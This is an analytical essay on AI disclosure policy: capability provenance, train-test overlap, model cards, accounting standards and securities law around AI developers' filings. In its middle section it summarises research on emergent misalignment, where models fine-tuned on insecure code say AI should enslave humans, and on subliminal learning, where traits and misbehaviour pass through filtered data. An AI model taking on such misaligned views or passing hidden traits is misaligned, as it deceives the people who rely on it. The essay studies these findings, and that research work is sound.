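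Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, released to selected partners in April 2026, is a recent example. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) reports how often the model turned known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks. An earlier model, Opus 4.6, did this twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview did it 181 times. Anthropic also uses a five-level scale to grade the crashes its models cause in other software. Opus 4.6 reached the two lowest levels roughly 250 to 275 times and Mythos Preview about 600 times, slightly more than double. At the top level, complete control of the program, the count rose from zero to ten. One would expect this pattern if moderate gains on each step of an attack added up to a large gain on the whole attack, but the figures don't prove that this happened.

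Outside measurements support the claim that the model improved. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* gathered about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks and concluded that Mythos Preview was a major advance in developing attacks. The UK's AI Security Institute found that it was a step up from earlier models in a field that was already improving quickly.

In 2026, developers can forecast a model's average performance much better than they can forecast when a particular skill will appear. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss from far smaller training runs, and Rathi and Radford found that the loss on medical text changed predictably with scale even after filtering. Predicting a skill from the training data is harder. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says the link between training data and which abilities emerge is not yet fully understood. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight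 AI Model Risk Management* lists as an open question whether dangerous abilities can arise from data that has passed a safety filter.

### Effects that a description of the data would miss

Two recent findings show that an accurate description of training data can leave readers with the wrong expectations about the model. The first is emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task causes bad behaviour across many subjects. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o extra training on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained a security flaw, with no comment or explanation. The model then gave harmful answers to about 20% of a set of ordinary questions unrelated to code, for instance saying that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. The rate was about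 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 after the same kind of training.

One of the comparison models was trained on the same flawed code, but in its data the user explicitly asked for insecure examples, for instance to teach a class. It did not become broadly misaligned. The description "6,000 coding tasks with insecure solutions" would fit both datasets. Betley and colleagues suggest that the apparent intention behind the answers made the difference, though they say much about the mechanism is still unclear. Part of the explanation may be that broad misbehaviour is easier to learn than narrow misbehaviour. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo et al., 2026) found that a generally misaligned model fitted the training data better than one that misbehaved only on the narrow task.

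In the second finding, subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from data that seems unrelated to it. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) told a teacher model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed everything except numbers and punctuation, then trained a second copy of the same model, the student, on the sequences. The student named the owl as its favourite animal in more than 60% of its answers, up from 12% before the training. A student trained on numbers from a misaligned teacher also picked up its misbehaviour, giving misaligned answers about 10% of the time, even though the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666.

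Cloud and colleagues attribute the trait's transfer to the teacher and student starting with the same parameters. When the student learns to imitate the teacher's numbers, its parameters tend to move in the direction the teacher's parameters moved when it gained the trait. They prove that this happens for a single, sufficiently small training step, and they found that the effect mostly disappeared when the two models had different origins.

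Skills can pass between models in the same way. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher model to count letters in lists of words. They then had it answer 11,000 unrelated questions and removed anything about counting letters or spelling. A student model trained on those answers improved at counting letters from 27.3% to 44.1%. A control student scored 26.6%; its training data differed only in that the answers came from the teacher before its letter-counting training. With a different training setup, the student reached 59.8%.

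There is good reason to doubt that this matters much in ordinary training. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that the effect depended on LoRA, a method that saves computation by training a small set of added parameters and leaving the original ones unchanged. The effect disappeared when they trained all of the model's parameters, and it usually weakened or disappeared when they changed the model's standing instructions. Dubiński and colleagues also used LoRA. In their hardest test, predicting the output of a random mathematical function, the student picked up the skill only when it learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next token, not just from its text.

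Researchers also disagree about whether a trait can pass between unrelated models. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Qwen model told to love cats wrote a million number sequences. A Qwen student trained on them named the cat in 57% to 80% of its answers, while a student from Meta's Llama family went from never naming it to naming it in a few percent of answers. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) found some transfer between small models that started from different random parameters. A shared origin therefore seems to strengthen the effect but doesn't seem necessary for it.

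Even if the effect is small in practice, it is a reason to disclose which model wrote the training data. In the letter-counting experiment, a description of the data's content would be the same for both students, and only the writer's identity would distinguish them. The model's public name would not have been enough, because both writers were versions of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. A useful disclosure would also include whether the developer had given the writer extra training or special instructions, and whether it shared a base with the new model. OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra names some of the models that wrote its training data, while Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.1 names none.

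### How developers explain their own models

A developer's claim about where an ability came from is measured if the developer reports a comparison that isolates the cause, inferred if the evidence fits the cause but leaves other explanations open, and asserted if the developer gives no evidence. An asserted claim may well be true, since developers know things about their training that outsiders can't check. OpenAI's conclusion that GPT-4's exam skills came mainly from pre-training counts as measured.

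OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) contains both measured and inferred claims. From GPT-5.1 onwards, OpenAI's models mentioned goblins and gremlins more and more often. The company found that ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality setting produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of those that mentioned goblins. It then directly measured how the reward designed to encourage the Nerdy style scored answers that contained these words and answers to the same training problems that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets, the answers with the words tended to score higher.

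OpenAI inferred that the habit had spread from responses written with the Nerdy instructions to those written without them, because mentions of the creatures rose by almost the same proportion in both during training. It also found many creature words in the model-written examples used to train GPT-5.5, which could have reinforced the habit. This explanation is plausible, but a shared cause elsewhere in training could also have raised both rates. OpenAI could have checked this by training a copy without the Nerdy reward, but it doesn't report doing so. Its fix both removed the reward and filtered out examples with creature words, so any later decline wouldn't show which change had mattered more.

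Anthropic gave much less evidence for the origin of Mythos Preview's security skills. Carlini and colleagues write, "We did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these capabilities," and call the skills "a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy." Anthropic measured the improvement in these skills but only asserted both claims about their origin.

The same article does make some other explanations less likely. Mythos Preview found flaws that nobody had known about, so it can't have learned of them from its training data, though it could have learned the general methods from published security research. Anthropic also used the same simple scaffold as in its earlier searches, so better tools are unlikely to explain the gain. Readers still can't tell from this whether the improvement came from coding practice, reasoning practice or security material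 in the training data.

Anthropic could have included security exercises in a broad set of programming tasks and still say that it hadn't explicitly trained the model to attack software. A newsletter article, *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, dropped the word "explicitly" and said that Anthropic had not trained the model on security-related tasks. This turned a statement about the company's aims into a stronger claim about its data, which Anthropic did not make.

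The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how its model gained some of its abilities. Beam's developers trained one teacher with large-scale reinforcement learning and another for safety and alignment, then distilled both teachers' abilities into the final model. This is more specific than Anthropic's account because it identifies a training step and each teacher's purpose. The report is probably reliable about what the developers did, since they ran the training themselves. But it doesn't measure how much each teacher contributed to any ability, and a description of the procedure can't replace that measurement.

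Anthropic could strengthen its account of Mythos Preview without training another model. It could disclose whether the reinforcement learning tasks included finding or exploiting security flaws, which its records should show. If it saved copies of the model during training, it could run the Firefox test on them and report when in training the skill appeared.

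## What makes a disclosure useful for a decision

Even when a developer can trace an ability to its source, publishing the result only helps if someone would act on it. Accountants face the same problem, because a company could fill its annual report with true facts that no investor needs. They call information decision-useful if it can change a reader's decision. Their standard is a good starting point for AI, though it needs some additions.

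### The accounting standard

The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB) sets the rules for company accounts in the United States, and the International Accounting Standards Board (IASB) sets them for many other countries. In 2004, the two boards began a joint project on the principles behind those rules (FASB, 2014). A draft from the IFRS Foundation, the IASB's parent body, has a chapter on the qualities of "decision-useful" information.

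FASB's *Conceptual Framework for Financial Reporting* (2018) requires useful information to be relevant and to represent the facts faithfully. Information is relevant if it could affect a decision, by helping readers predict something or by confirming or correcting what they believed. A faithful representation is as complete, neutral and free from error as possible. It can be an estimate if the company labels it as one and explains how it made the estimate and how far readers can rely on it. Allowing estimates suits AI disclosures, because most accounts of where a model's abilities come from are estimates.

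A statement can be faithful without being useful. FASB gives the example of a company that receives property through a government grant. Reporting that the property cost nothing would be accurate, but it probably wouldn't help an investor much.

Relevant and faithful information is more useful if it is also comparable, verifiable, timely and understandable. Information is comparable if readers can use it to judge one company against another. It is verifiable if independent, knowledgeable observers could agree that it is faithful, and timely if it arrives before the decision. To be understandable, it doesn't have to be written for everyone. FASB assumes that readers know something about business and study the report carefully, and it accepts that even they may need an adviser. It also warns that leaving out complicated matters to make a report easier to read can make the report misleading.

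FASB recommends that a company start with the most relevant kind of information and, if it can't obtain that or represent it faithfully, try the next most relevant kind. For Mythos Preview's security skills, Anthropic could skip the costly retraining experiment and disclose whether the training included security tasks.

### From a fact to a change in conduct

Lawmakers who require disclosure usually want both to inform readers and to change how the discloser behaves. *From Food to Finance* (Fung, Graham and colleagues, 2005) describes how this can happen. Readers have to receive a fact, understand it and change what they do. The discloser then has to notice that change and adjust its own conduct to keep their business or support.

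Restaurant hygiene grades in Los Angeles County are a clear example of useful disclosure. In 1997, the county began requiring restaurants to display a grade of A, B or C in the front window. Diners see the grade while they are choosing where to eat, and they couldn't easily have found out about the restaurant's hygiene themselves. Research suggests that hygiene improved and that fewer people went to hospital with food-related illnesses. By contrast, a company choosing between three AI models has to search three long system cards for facts that the developers may have described differently or left out.

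Readers may also use a fact in ways that lawmakers didn't intend. US laws disclosing where convicted sex offenders live were meant to help residents stay alert, but some neighbours used the information to attack offenders. Fung and colleagues examined 15 American disclosure systems and found that some worked very well, some moderately well and some not at all. A later book, *Full Disclosure* (Fung, Graham and Weil, 2007), studied 18 policies and found that the information was often incomplete, incomprehensible or irrelevant to the people it was for.

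The person who acts on a disclosure doesn't have to be the person the law protects. American banks have to report their mortgage lending by race, gender and income. After early figures suggested discrimination, Congress allowed regulators to consider the data when deciding whether to approve bank mergers. This gave banks a reason to lend more fairly, even if borrowers never read the reports.

A disclosure can be useful even if it doesn't change the developer's behavior. A buyer who learns that a model's test score is inflated can choose another model.

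### What a true statement is worth

Suppose a company thinks it 30% likely that a model's high test score comes from train-test overlap. If it does, deploying the model will lose the company $100,000. Otherwise, deploying it will gain $50,000. Without further information, the company can expect to gain:

0.7 × $50,000 − 0.3 × $100,000 = $5,000

The company therefore deploys the model, because it would otherwise gain nothing. If the developer truthfully states whether the score comes from overlap, the company can avoid the bad case. Its expected gain then rises to 0.7 × $50,000 = $35,000, so the statement is worth $30,000 to it.

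Now suppose half the developers whose scores come from overlap deny it. The company will deploy in half of the bad cases, at an expected cost of 0.15 × $100,000 = $15,000, which leaves it with $20,000. If they all deny it, every developer makes the same statement, and the company is back to $5,000.

The damage that lying does also depends on how suspicious the buyer was to begin with. The last column of this table shows the expected gain of a second company, which thinks overlap is 50% likely:

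| What developers disclose | Buyer who thinks overlap 30% likely | Buyer who thinks overlap 50% likely |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $5,000 | $0 |
| The truth in every case | $35,000 | $25,000 |
| A quarter of guilty developers lie | $27,500 | $12,500 |
| Half of guilty developers lie | $20,000 | $0 |
| All guilty developers lie | $5,000 | $0 |

Without disclosure, the suspicious company wouldn't deploy the model. A truthful statement would be worth $25,000 to it, but if half of the guilty developers lie, a denial is too unreliable to justify deployment. The statement is then worthless to this company, even though most developers are telling the truth. An audit that stopped the lying would restore the $25,000 value.

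A true statement can also be worthless if it wouldn't change the decision. If the model would earn the company $10,000 even if its score were inflated, the company would deploy it either way. The developer's statement would also be less useful if the company could cheaply test the model on its own unpublished work.

### Readers and their decisions

The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) lists the people whom the EU's training-content summary should help. They include copyright holders, people whose personal data developers used, companies that build products on a model, and researchers. It adds that information about distillation and training on user data may help users and companies understand how developers used their models and data. Insurers and voters are not on the list, but they have decisions to make too:

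| Reader | Decision | A fact that could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Business buyer | Whether to deploy a model, and with which scaffold | How much train-test overlap there was, and which tools and how many attempts produced a score |
| Consumer | Which assistant to use, and what to tell it | Whether the developer trains on users' conversations |
| Rights-holder | Whether to license a work, opt out or sue | Whether that work is in the training data |
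| Person whose data was used | Whether to object or ask for deletion | Whether the training data includes information about them |
| Researcher | Which results to trust, and what to study next | Which models generated the training data |
| Insurer | Whether to cover a product, and at what price | Whether the product shares a base or teacher model with other insured products |
| Regulator | Whether to investigate or ask for more tests | Whether training included tasks close to a dangerous ability |
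| Voter | Which AI policies to support | How much a rival country's models gained from distillation |

Insurers care about shared origins because one flaw in a common base model could lead to claims on many products at once. The voter's question is very important, but nobody can yet answer it reliably, so stating a figure confidently would fail the accountants' test of faithful representation.

Consumers may have the fewest options for acting on a disclosure. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, point out that most developers train on as much of the internet as they can. For example, every model that writes news well may need copyrighted text. A consumer who objects would then have no comparable model to switch to, so disclosure wouldn't change their choice, though a regulator or court could still use it.

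These readers can also have opposing interests. A publisher may want to know which books a developer used so that it can sue the developer, which gives the developer a reason to be vague. That vagueness can also keep a hospital from finding out whether the model was trained on recent medical texts.

### The least disclosure that serves an aim

Shen and colleagues argue that many disclosure laws don't require the information that their stated aims depend on. To show this, they divide data transparency into two kinds of description and three kinds of access:

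- Level 1a, dataset information, describes what is in the data and how the developer processed it.
- Level 1b, supply-chain information, covers how the developer collected or licensed the data, and who labelled it.
- Level 2a, membership access, lets someone ask whether a particular document is in the training data.
- Level 2b, subset access, opens part of the data, such as a sample.
- Level 2c, full access, opens all the data for at least one part of training or testing.

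They then match each aim to the least disclosure that could serve it. The main pairs are:

| Aim | Least disclosure needed |
|---|---|
| Choose a product that was not trained on personal data | 1a |
| Find out whether one's own name or likeness is in the data | 2a |
| Check whether the data represents a population | 2b or 2c |
| Find out whether a developer used a particular copyrighted work | 2a |
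| Check that the developer had licences | 1b |
| Check that the developer respected other companies' terms of use | 1b |
| Be assured that the developer kept test questions out of training | 1a |
| Check whether particular test questions are in the data | 2a |
| Choose a product whose data workers received fair pay | 1b |

A description is often enough for someone who wants to know about a developer's general practice, but someone who wants to know whether a model was trained on their own book, photograph or test needs to be able to ask. Shen and colleagues found no policy that required developers to let people find out whether their personal data was used in training. For copyright, the European Commission only recommends that developers answer rights-holders' questions about websites not listed in the public summary of training data.

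If membership access relies on searching for exact phrases, it can miss reworded or translated text, as OLMoTrace can. A model can also reproduce a passage that was never in its training data by joining fragments from other texts, so its output doesn't prove that the developer copied the passage.

The table also gives the minimum disclosure that could serve each aim, assuming the developer is honest. Consumers can't check whether a product's training data contains no personal information or whether its data workers received fair pay. To find out, regulators might need access to the data or complaints from people who know what happened.

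Shen and colleagues deliberately limit their analysis to data, so the table has no row for a reader who wants to know where an ability came from. Even full access to the data might not help that reader, because it doesn't show which part of the data produced the ability. Similarly, Shen and colleagues note that representative data doesn't guarantee an unbiased model, and that a developer can sometimes correct for unrepresentative data during training.

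### Testing four disclosures

A range for the number of training tokens is of little use to most readers making a decision. The European Commission's form asks developers to choose among three broad ranges, and Astra's text data is in the highest. The range is easy to understand and probably accurate. But most leading models presumably fall into the top range, so it won't help a buyer choose between them, and it reveals nothing about a particular author's work. It might help a regulator distinguish a small model from a large one.

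An insurer can use a list of teacher models to see which products might share a flaw, researchers can look for traits that passed from teacher to student, and a teacher's owner can ask whether the developer broke its terms. Buyers also need to know what the developer used each teacher for, such as writing practice questions or worked answers, so the list should include this. Companies could watermark their models' outputs, as Shen and colleagues suggest, to detect when a rival leaves a teacher off its list.

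A report on train-test overlap could change the decision in the buyer's example. In *Language model developers should report train-test overlap*, Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2024) compare such a report to the confidence intervals statisticians publish with their results. They examined 30 developers' main models, using results published before September 2024, and found enough public information about overlap for only nine. Four of the nine had open training data, and the developers of the other five had published an analysis of overlap or explained how they filtered out test questions.

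Outsiders can estimate overlap without seeing the training data. They can give a model the beginning of a test question and see whether it completes the rest, or check whether it has memorised the order of the questions. Zhang and colleagues warn that these methods work only under certain conditions and that a developer could train its model to hide what it has memorised. New or private tests reduce the problem, but new tests lose this advantage as they age, and outsiders have to trust whoever runs a private one.

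An overlap report may still not be detailed enough to judge a model's score on the test a buyer cares about. Zhang and colleagues use GPT-4 as a warning, though it was one of the nine models that met their minimum standard. OpenAI had reported no contamination in its results on problems from Codeforces, a programming competition site. A later check found that GPT-4 solved all ten of the pre-2021 problems tried and none of the more recent ones. The sample was small, but it suggests that a general analysis isn't enough. For each test, a useful report would give the overlap, the method used to measure it, and the score without the overlapping questions.

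A statement that an ability was unintended is useful to fewer people. A buyer who needs a model that can find software flaws may not care whether the developer planned that ability. A regulator might, because an unplanned ability suggests that the next model could have others, and that tests limited to the developer's training goals could miss them. The statement is hard to verify because it concerns the developer's intentions. When information can't be verified yet, FASB recommends disclosing the assumptions and methods behind it. For an AI developer, that would mean disclosing the related training tasks and any earlier forecast of the ability.

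### The case against mandated disclosure

The best-known critics of mandated disclosure doubt that better design would help much. In *More Than You Wanted to Know*, Ben-Shahar (2014) writes that disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed, and can do more harm than good". Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2010) made this argument earlier in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*, where they reviewed evidence from consumer credit, medical consent, contracts and other fields. They accept that information can help people, but they object to laws that make a specialist give a standard set of facts to someone facing an unfamiliar choice.

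A law requiring disclosure works only if lawmakers choose the right facts, companies present them well, and readers find, understand and use them. Ben-Shahar and Schneider think these conditions are rarely all met. Many people don't want to make complicated decisions. In one study, patients rated their wish for information at 80 out of 100, but their wish to make their own medical decisions at only 33. Disclosures also pile up, so each new one competes with the rest for attention. *TMI?* (Bubb 2015) reports that Ben-Shahar and Schneider later counted 49 disclosure documents in a typical mortgage closing.

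Ben-Shahar and Schneider also list harms of disclosure. Collecting information costs a small company nearly as much as a large one, which makes it harder for new companies to compete. Disclosure can also weaken other protections. A court may refuse to enforce an oppressive contract term because the seller hid it, but the seller has a better defence if the customer signed a form disclosing it. Lawmakers who have passed a disclosure law may feel they have dealt with the problem and never attempt a stronger law.

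One reply is that ordinary people don't have to read disclosures if experts read them for them. Fung and colleagues describe how brokers, analysts and fund managers use company accounts to advise investors. Shen and colleagues likewise want AI disclosure to serve journalists, academics and nonprofit groups who can explain it to consumers.

Ben-Shahar and Schneider anticipated this reply, arguing that even sophisticated customers seldom read disclosures, and that those who do may get better terms for themselves without helping anyone else. For example, the cable company Comcast let customers opt out of compulsory arbitration if they notified it within 30 days, which benefited only those who had found the clause. Consumer groups read disclosures on other people's behalf, but they can obtain information without a legal mandate and often rely on their own product tests.

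This last argument is weaker for AI. An independent laboratory can measure how many software bugs a model fixes, but it can't reliably determine whether the model trained on those bugs. Zhang and colleagues obtained new information about three more models by asking developers, but they still couldn't assess most of the 30 models. Many readers who need provenance information, such as researchers, insurers and large buyers, also have more expertise than a patient or a first-time borrower.

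The business-law scholar Eric Orts replies in The Regulatory Review's *Defending Disclosure* with examples such as fuel-economy figures, greenhouse gas reports and company accounts. He adds that having to produce a report can make a company examine its own conduct, even before anyone reads it. This could apply to a developer that had never checked its training data for test questions. His other examples, passports and tax returns, are less convincing, because people give that information to the state rather than to a public choosing between products.

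Bubb accepts much of the critique but rejects a general presumption against disclosure, and he wants evidence on which disclosures work. He also argues that a disclosure can influence quick, intuitive choices without teaching people much, and he thinks a simple score may be useful in some settings. Los Angeles's restaurant grades show the appeal of a score. A single grade for a model's provenance would be harder to design because a publisher and an insurer need different facts.

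### Whether anyone uses model cards

There is little evidence of this kind for AI. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) reports the closest thing to an experiment, using models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share them. In November 2022, one of the researchers, a Hugging Face employee, wrote detailed model cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation. The cards averaged about 600 words and took about 40 minutes each to write. The researchers then compared these models' weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after the cards were added with those of 92 similar models whose cards they had not changed.

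They added the cards in two batches, a week apart. Downloads of the 26 models in the first batch rose by 2.2%, compared with 2.4% for the models without new cards. Downloads of the 16 models in the second batch rose by 29.0% (95% confidence interval 10.6% to 47.5%), while downloads of the comparison models did not change significantly.

Liang and colleagues suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the first batch. The holiday doesn't explain much, because it fell on November 24, within three weeks of both uploads, and the comparison models went through it too. With so few models, chance could account for much of the difference between the batches.

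Later evidence is broader but shows only correlations. *Learning From the Best* (2026) examined 66,909 models on Hugging Face for features linked to downloads and likes. It recommends that cards include complete instructions, working code examples and links to the underlying research, which suggests that many readers use cards to get a model running. The study didn't separately examine the sections on limitations and intended uses, which someone deciding whether to adopt the model would need. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) argues that cards still focus on how developers built a model and do too little for the people who deploy it.

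*Interactive Model Cards* (2022) reports hour-long interviews in which analysts, some of whom programmed every week and some hardly ever, compared an ordinary model card with an interactive one. According to *MetaGAI* (2026), the analysts understood the model's behaviour better with the interactive version. The interviews didn't follow the analysts through a real purchase or deployment, so they don't show whether better understanding led to better decisions.

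Downloads are a poor measure of that last step too. A card that describes a serious flaw should deter some people from downloading the model, so a useful disclosure could reduce downloads. A better experiment would offer the same models to buyers with different needs, show the provenance information to only some of the buyers, and compare how often those with and without it chose a model that later worked for their task.

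## What securities law makes companies disclose

US companies have had to publish information for investors since the 1930s, so economists have had far longer to measure the effects of these disclosures than those of model cards. AI developers are now entering the same system. On October 26, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company submits to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before it first sells shares to the public.

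### How the system works

Congress created the disclosure system with the Securities Act of 1933 and the Securities Exchange Act of 1934. Under the 1933 law, a company that wants to sell shares to the public files a registration statement, most of which is the prospectus that investors read. SEC staff can review the statement and send comments, and the company then amends it. Anthropic submitted a confidential draft in June 2026, four months before it filed publicly. Law360's *AI Giant Anthropic Launches Plans For Estimated $61B IPO* reports that the company set a price range in November. The SEC doesn't vouch for the prospectus, and the cover of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy" of it.

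Under the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, a listed company files an annual report and shorter reports during the year. It also has four business days to report certain events, such as a change of auditor or a cyberattack that it judges material.

A set of rules called Regulation S-K lists what these documents must cover apart from the accounts, including the company's business, lawsuits and execut
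pay. In a section called "management's discussion and analysis", executives explain the company's results and describe known trends and uncertainties that are reasonably likely to affect them. Under "risk factors", the company describes what makes its shares a risky investment. Because every company covers the same items, investors can compare companies and notice omissions.

Independent accountants audit the financial statements but not the risk factors or the product description. If a developer described its training data in a prospectus, its auditor would normally read the passage only to see whether it conflicted with the financial statements.

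The chief executive, the senior finance officers and most of the directors have to sign the registration statement. Under Section 11 of the 1933 law, people who bought the shares can sue if the statement was false on a material point, or if it left out a material fact that the rules required or that readers needed to avoid being misled. They don't have to show that anyone intended to mislead them. The company has almost no defence, but directors and the banks that sold the shares can avoid liability by proving that they investigated with reasonable care.

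Rule 10b-5, which the SEC adopted under the 1934 law, applies to a company's statements in almost any medium. Investors who sue under it have to prove that the company meant to deceive them or was reckless, and that the deception caused their loss. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that they can't sue under the rule over pure silence, though they can sue over half-truths. What a company has to disclose therefore depends largely on the SEC's standard items. Regulation S-K has none for training data, so a developer can often leave the subject out. But a developer that claims it trained only on licensed data can be liable if the claim is false or misleading.

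Congress gave forecasts more protection in 1995. A listed company is safe from private lawsuits over a forecast if it labels the statement as a forecast and adds meaningful warnings, or if investors can't prove that the company knew the forecast was false. This safe harbour doesn't cover first sales of shares to the public, so Anthropic couldn't rely on it for its prospectus. It also doesn't cover statements of present fact, so it might protect a listed developer that wrongly predicted its next model's cyber skills, but not one that lied about its current model's skills.

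### When a fact is material

The Supreme Court defined materiality in *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), a case about what a company had told its shareholders before a vote on a takeover. An omitted fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important in deciding how to vote. The fact must significantly change the "total mix" of information available. The Court rejected a looser test covering any fact a shareholder "might" find important, because it feared that managers worried about lawsuits would "bury the shareholders in an avalanche of trivial information".

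Many important facts concern events that may never happen. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), a manufacturer had falsely denied three times that it was in merger talks. The Court applied the *TSC* test to Rule 10b-5 and held that the materiality of an uncertain event depends on its probability and magnitude, judged in light of the company's activity as a whole.

Suppose a developer discovers that its main model can break into well-defended computer networks, and thinks there is a 10% chance that the government will force it to withdraw the model for three months. The developer's quarterly revenue is $16.8 billion, the same as Anthropic's in the third quarter of 2026 (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*), and half of that comes from this model. A withdrawal would cost it up to $8.4 billion, so the expected loss is up to $840 million, or 5% of a quarter's revenue. Accountants often use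 5% as a rough threshold for whether an error in the accounts is material, though SEC staff have warned against relying on it alone.

If the chance of withdrawal were 1%, the expected loss would be only 0.5% of the quarter's revenue. The fact could still be material, because investors may care about even a small chance of losing half the quarter's sales. A company ten times larger that sold the same model would have a weaker reason to disclose the same 10% risk, because the capability would matter less to its shareholders even though it would be just as dangerous.

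One example is a forced withdrawal described in Anthropic's filing, which Zhou (2026) summarises in *The China Clause*. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department restricted exports of Anthropic's models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 worldwide. Anthropic suspended all customers' access to both models and restored it after the department lifted the restrictions.

Now suppose the same capability also has a 1% chance of helping attackers do $100 billion of damage to hospitals and banks, of which courts would make the developer pay $2 billion:

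| Event | Probability | Cost to the company | Cost left with outsiders | Company's expected cost | Outsiders' expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-month withdrawal | 10% | $8.4 billion | not counted | $840 million | not counted |
| Major attack | 1% | $2 billion | $98 billion | $20 million | $980 million |

The outsiders' expected loss from an attack is larger than the company's expected loss from a withdrawal. But under the *Basic* rule, the attack counts as a $20 million problem, about 0.1% of a quarter's revenue. A real attack would probably also drive away customers and lead to new regulation, which would raise the company's cost. The harm to hospitals would still count only to the extent that it reduced the value of the shares.

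In *Matrixx Initiatives v. Siracusano* (2011), the Court also unanimously rejected a company's argument that reports of harm were immaterial because there were too few to show a statistically significant link to its product. Matrixx had received reports that some users of its cold remedy Zicam, which brought in about 70% of its sales, had lost their sense of smell. Most evidence about the source of an AI model's ability is also incomplete. By the same reasoning, a developer couldn't treat good evidence that a training task had produced a dangerous ability as immaterial just because nobody had checked by training a second model without that task.

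### The evidence from finance

Early studies found little benefit from mandatory disclosure. *Public Regulation of the Securities Markets* (1964), by the economist George Stigler, compared how shares first sold in 1923–28, before the SEC existed, and shares first sold in 1949–55 performed against the market in the years after their sale. The later shares did little better on average. Their returns varied less, which Stigler's critics counted as a benefit, but this could also mean that riskier new companies had stopped selling shares to the public.

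In *Required Disclosure and the Stock Market* (1973), George Benston tested whether investors benefited when a 1934 law required companies to publish their sales. About three-fifths of the New York Stock Exchange companies he studied had published their sales before the law. If the requirement helped investors, the other companies' shares should have behaved differently once they had to comply, but he found no measurable benefit. However, his test covered only one added figure, and companies on the exchange already published a good deal about their finances.

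Congress created a better test in 1964, when it extended the disclosure rules to large companies whose shares traded outside the main exchanges. *Mandated Disclosure, Stock Returns, and the 1964 Securities Acts Amendments* (2006), by Michael Greenstone, Paul Oyer and Annette Vissing-Jorgensen, compares these companies with ones on the exchanges, which already had to comply. Between the proposal and the date the law took effect, the most affected companies' shares returned 11.5 to 22.1 percentage points more than expected. They also gained about 3.5% in the weeks around the announcement that each company had begun to comply.

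The larger estimate covers a long period, so other things could have caused some of the difference between the two groups. The 1964 law also brought in rules on shareholder votes and insider trading, so disclosure may not explain the whole gain. Greenstone and his co-authors couldn't tell how much of the gain was new wealth and how much came from managers who could no longer profit at shareholders' expense. Still, theirs is the strongest evidence of the three, because it compares companies in the same years. But it concerns only benefits to shareholders, and other people also have an interest in AI.

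A study of mine safety is closer to the AI case. After 2010, US mine owners that filed with the SEC had to include their safety records in their financial reports. The records were already on a regulator's website, so the law changed where they appeared and who was responsible for them. *The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports* (Hans Christensen and colleagues, 2017) compared these owners' mines with mines whose owners didn't file with the SEC. Safety citations fell by 11% and injuries by 13% relative to the other mines, while labour productivity fell by about 0.9%. Share prices and mutual funds' holdings suggested investors had become more aware of safety.

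A few months before the law passed, an explosion at a listed company's mine had killed 29 people, which may have put extra pressure on listed owners. Even so, the study gives a reason to move facts from a website into a report that executives sign. Congress also required companies to disclose these records whether or not each violation was material to investors.

Risk factor sections have a worse reputation. Travis Dyer, Mark Lang and Lorien Stice-Lawrence (2017) found that the median US annual report grew from 23,000 words in 1996 to almost 50,000 in 2013, and that longer risk factor sections were one of the main causes. The reports also became more repetitive and less specific. Ole-Kristian Hope, Danqi Hu and Hai Lu (2016) measured how many names, places, dates and amounts each risk section contained, and found that investors reacted more strongly to the more specific sections. John Campbell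 and colleagues (2014) found that companies facing more risk wrote more about it, so even repetitive sections can contain some information.

Microsoft's annual reports show how a warning about AI becomes boilerplate. In 2018 the company told investors that AI algorithms may be flawed and that datasets may be insufficient or biased, and in 2024 it repeated the warning with only slight changes. The warning was probably true in both years, but investors couldn't learn from it which dataset or product had a problem.

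### What AI developers tell investors

Anthropic's risk section is exceptionally long, at 69,800 words compared with 15,600 when Meta went public (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings, pointed out that companies going public commonly list many risks (CBS News, *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). In 2020 the SEC tried to shorten these sections by requiring a summary of any longer than 15 pages, about a sixth of the length of Anthropic's.

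The passages that reporters and commentators have picked out treat training data, distillation and unexpected behaviour as threats to the business. *Anthropic's IPO S1 defends fair use in acquiring & using training data* (ChatGPTIsEatingtheWorld, 2026) quotes Anthropic's statement that courts haven't settled how copyright law applies to model training. The company defends its own conduct as fair use. An investor needs to know about the legal uncertainty because losing in court could be expensive, but a publisher would need to know which works Anthropic used.

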